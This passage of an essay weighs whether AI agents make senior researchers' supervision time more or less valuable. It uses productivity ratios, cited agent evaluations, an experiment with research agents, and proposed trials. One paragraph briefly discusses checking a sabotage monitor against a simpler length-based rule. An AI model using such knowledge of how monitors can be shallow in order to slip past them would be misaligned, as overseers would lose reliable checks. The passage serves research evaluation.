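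In November, Epoch again used its own work to test six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

These limits may not last. Hong and colleagues note that Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), at the evaluation group METR, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. However, an agent that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because someone still has to find the part that is wrong, and that may take longer than fixing it.

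AI agents look more useful for checking research than for producing new ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 research agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote studies and reviewed each other's work. They checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. In the first laboratory to take part, about a third of the 62 agents openly corrected mistakes in their own studies before publishing.

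An agent that reran the sabotage monitor's script would have a good chance of noticing the order of the rows, but it might not compare the monitor with a length check. A senior could write a standing instruction to look for the simplest rule that scores nearly as well as the monitor, and every junior's agent could then follow it. Some of a senior's habits may be easier to pass on to agents than to people once the senior has put them into words.

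Choosing what to try next seems harder to hand over. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as a method human researchers had recently published, which has a model learn from its own past mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Most juniors would presumably fail this test too, so it is better evidence about replacing seniors than about replacing juniors.

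### Whether AI makes a senior hour cheaper or dearer

The simplest reason to expect juniors to need less senior time is that AI will answer some of their questions. In the escalation example, each junior brought a senior four 15-minute questions a week. If AI answered three of them and the fourth took 30 minutes because it was harder, the same senior could support 20 juniors instead of ten.

However, people interviewed by MATS Research said that senior engineers get much more out of coding agents than junior engineers do, because seniors notice when the code is badly designed and correct the agent. Juniors, they said, often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later. The interviewees expected that within two to five years there would be less demand for juniors who mainly carry out technical work, and more for people with research taste who can direct AI systems. MATS has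 not formally checked how well its similar report from 2024 predicted demand, so the timing in particular is uncertain.

Agents raise *p* only if they help seniors more than juniors:

new *p* = old *p* × (how many times more a senior gets done ÷ how many times more a junior gets done)

If agents triple what a senior gets done in an hour and let a junior do 1.5 times as much, *p* rises from 4 to 8, which makes the ten hours of pairing in the worked example look doubtful. If they instead triple what a junior gets done and let a senior do 1.5 times as much, *p* falls to 2.

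Earlier studies would support the second case. Shen and Tamkin note that AI assistants in call centres, consulting, writing and software have mostly helped less experienced workers more than experienced ones. The interviewees could still be right about agents. A call-centre worker can see fairly quickly whether a suggested answer solves the customer's problem, but the value of an agent's experiment depends on whether somebody can tell when it is wrong.

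*p* can also rise without seniors becoming any more productive. It is measured in junior hours, which become less valuable if agents take over the work that made them valuable. A junior's weekly output would then offset less of the supervision they need, and the case for training them would depend more on how likely they were to become senior.

Agents can also make a senior's decisions more consequential. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. That would pay for about 240 junior hours at the Anthropic fellowship's stipend of about $96 an hour. If an hour of a senior's thought prevented one wasted day of such spending, it would be worth far more than either value of *p* in the worked example. However, few juniors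 direct agents on that scale.

More output also means more checking, as the core developers found when contributors began using Copilot. Suppose a junior researcher takes up 90 minutes of a senior's time each week, with an hour spent on four questions and half an hour on checking one result. With agents, the junior brings only one 15-minute question but produces three results, which raises the total to 105 minutes. If an AI checker could reliably clear half of the results, the total would fall to 60 minutes. Saving senior time therefore depends largely on whether seniors can trust AI checks enough to skip their own.

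They could also decide to check less, because many mistakes take less time to repair with agents. In the earlier example, two hours of review, valued at 8 junior hours, saved an expected 20 junior hours because a missed error would waste 400. If agents could redo most of the work and the loss fell to 100 junior hours, the review would save only 5 and would no longer be worth doing. That reasoning is risky for results that decide whether a company releases a model, because the time needed to repeat the experiment is not the main loss from an error there.

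In the short run, senior researchers' time seems more likely to become more valuable than less. AI agents have improved most at the well-defined work that juniors usually do, and they still make mistakes that take judgment to notice. But the evidence is largely from interviews and tests of agents working alone, which don't measure how much more seniors and juniors get done with agents.

An organisation could measure that directly by randomly assigning similar projects to seniors and juniors, with and without agents, and having outside researchers grade the results without knowing who produced them. It would have to count the time other people spent checking and repairing the work, or a junior who produced a lot of bad code would look productive. Seniors could also log their hours on planning, coding help, checking and choosing directions for a few months before and after their juniors started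 using agents. That would show whether the time seniors saved on answering questions exceeded the time added by checking.

Job adverts would be poor evidence of whether a lack of senior time was limiting junior hiring. An organisation might hire fewer juniors because its seniors were too busy to supervise them, or because AI agents did the work more cheaply, and these reasons have different implications for how seniors should spend their time.

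Finding out how juniors' reliance on agents affects the supply of senior researchers would require following juniors for a year or more and testing how well those who had relied heavily on agents could find planted errors without them. Neither a trial nor a log would show this. If the heavy users found fewer errors than other juniors, senior time could become easier to get now, because juniors ask fewer questions, but scarcer in a few years, because fewer of those juniors would have become senior.
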